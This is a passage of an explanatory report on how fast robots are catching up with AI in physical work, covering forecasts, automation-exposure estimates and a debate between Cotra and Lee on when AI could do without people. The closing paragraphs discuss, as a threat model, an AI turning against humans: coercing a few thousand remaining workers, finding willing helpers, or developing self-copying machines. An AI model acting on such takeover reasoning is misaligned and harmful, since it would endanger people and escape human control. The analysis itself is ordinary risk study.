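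Wang has a commercial interest because he sells robots, but his criterion can be tested if someone specifies the tasks and settings. Figure's 56% success rate in unfamiliar homes is well below 80%, and it covers only three chores. Wang's dates are also hard to fit together. If the contact problems take three years to solve, they will last until late 2029, so a turning point in 2027 would require either a faster solution or an industry that can grow quickly without one. Rivière and Denain think people would want more than 90% reliability at home, so a robot that met Wang's standard would still fail too often for many homes.

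Roboticists who have seen earlier waves of optimism expect a longer wait. Holson now thinks home robots are at least six years away. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Understanding AI also quotes him as saying that a technology rarely goes from a laboratory demonstration to a deployed robot in less than ten years.

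By this rule, VLAs, which Google introduced in 2023, shouldn't be at work before about 2033. Physical Intelligence's customers already use them, for example to fill a dump truck in Utah. Brooks could reply that these are small deployments with a lot of human support, and that the rule is about robots that work reliably on their own. Still, the first paid uses have come much sooner than the rule suggests.

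Expert surveys contain fewer predictions about physical work than about digital work. The panel's spring 2026 survey defined artificial general intelligence by performance in "primarily non-physical" occupations, so a system could meet the definition without being able to pick up a cup. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and if so, expected it in 2050. Such dates don't apply to all human work, though people sometimes quote them as if they did.

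In 2025, experts on the panel expected autonomous vehicles to go from 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips to 20% by the end of 2030, while the public expected 12% (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). To reach 20%, the share would have to rise 74-fold, doubling every ten to twelve months. Waymo's rides in California grew by only half in a year. The national share is probably rising faster because Waymo is expanding into other cities, but the experts' forecast now looks optimistic.

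On the forecasting platform Metaculus, 35 people have predicted how US employment of labourers and movers will change from its 2025 level. The reasons Metaculus lists for higher employment in 2030 include that walking robots aren't ready for mass use. Its reasons for lower employment in 2035 include that companies may soon be able to lease robots cheaply.

### Which work changes first

If the gap lasts, AI will automate desk work before most manual work. Anthropic's study of robots finds that about 80% of job tasks, by working time, are exposed to either language models or robots. A task counts as exposed if the technology can do it under some conditions, whether or not it will replace workers. Among physical jobs, driving and warehouse work are the most exposed. Nursing and general repair are much less exposed, because robots can do little of that work even in highly controlled settings.

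Anthropic also estimates that each year robots have become able to do about 2% of the physical work that was still beyond them. About a quarter of physical tasks are still beyond them, and at that rate it would take 34 years to halve that share. Like the 40-year estimate for costs, this assumes that slow past progress will continue at the same rate. The autumn's results suggest that the rate is rising, but block-stacking benchmarks are weak evidence about how well robots could do work like nursing.

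Whether AI learns to do digital work before physical work matters for wages. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models the US economy in 2030. In its scenarios with record-breaking growth, society becomes much richer, but wages and job prospects get worse for knowledge workers. Some of them might move into physical work, which would be in greater demand if AI couldn't do it.

Physical work could also limit growth. 최 reports that physical tasks make up 46% of working time in the United States. Suppose that producing some fixed basket of goods and services takes 100 hours, divided in the same proportion, and that AI makes the other 54 hours of work 100 times faster:

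46 + 54/100 ≈ 46.5 hours

The same labour can now produce 100 ÷ 46.5 ≈ 2.15 baskets. Making the AI another ten times faster raises this only to 2.17. If robots instead take over half of the physical hours, the total falls to about 23.5 hours and output rises to 4.25 baskets. Once AI has made the thinking fast, progress in robotics raises output far more than further progress in thinking.

The calculation leaves out several ways around the bottleneck. Better thinking can reduce the physical work a job requires, for example by designing a part that needs half as many screws. People would also buy more of whatever became cheap, such as software and medical advice, so the basket would change. And robots might eventually build more robots. Newman describes a widespread belief in San Francisco's AI scene that this will cause an economic "explosion". That would require robots that can do nearly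 every step of making a robot, because the steps that still needed people would limit how fast robots could be built.

### How long would AI need people?

AI systems depend on people to do physical work, such as running power stations, making chips and repairing cooling systems. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, and Lee discuss when AI systems could do without this help. Cotra calls AI self-sufficient if it could keep growing its own population after every human had died. It would need to do everything from mining quartz to etching chips.

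Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about whether robots are limited more by their AI models or their hardware. Cotra thinks the main limit is the models, so a better one could make existing robots much more useful. Lee thinks current robot hands aren't close to human ones, and that robots break down too often and cost too much to repair. Evidence from this autumn supports both views. In support of Cotra's, OpenAI's newer model did twice as well as the old one with XDOF's arms. But expert human operators folded shirts with a pair of industrial arms no more reliably than Physical Intelligence's model did,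 so a better model may not help much with that task on those arms.

They also disagree about scale. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the necessary human abilities to between 100 million and a billion affordable, repairable robots. Companies shipped about 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, an annual rate of about 44,000. Annual shipments would reach 100 million in about 11 years if they doubled every year, or in less than six if they kept quadrupling, as they did over the past year. Lee accepts that production and costs become predictable once a good design is mass-produced, but he doesn't think today's robots are good enough to start counting from.

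Knowledge that nobody has written down could be another obstacle. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know details like which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge by then, because automating those jobs is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could rediscover the rest by trial and error. Her first point is weaker for obscure suppliers than for chip factories, since nobody may have bothered to automate them. For those suppliers, she relies on general-purpose robots.

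The number of people AI needs could fall sharply long before it reaches zero. Lee and Cotra can both imagine a society in which an AI makes the decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces follow its instructions. Lee thinks this would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything cheaply, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Cotra suggests that a few thousand people might be enough if millions of robots did the rest of the work. Lee thinks it would take many more, because even if a robot can do 99% of a job, someone still has to be on site, at a mine in Chile for example, to do the last 1%.

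The number of workers an AI depends on affects the risk that it might turn against people. An AI that still needed tens of millions of workers, Cotra's guess for today, would destroy its own support by killing everyone. If it needed only a few thousand, it might be able to coerce them or find willing helpers. Cotra also considers a route without humanoid robots, in which a superintelligent AI directs laboratory research and develops tiny machines that copy themselves. Lee doubts that even a very intelligent system could discover such a technology quickly.

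Lee and Cotra would both change their minds in response to progress with robots. Lee would watch how many humanoid robots companies make, how much they cost and how easy they are to repair. Cheap, durable robots with mediocre hands would be enough to persuade him, since people could redesign machines to have bigger knobs. He would be less impressed by specialised robots that each need a person nearby. Cotra would count specialised robots too, if they took over more of the work of making chips and electricity. She wants someone to map all of that work, estimate how many people it still needs, and track how the number changes.
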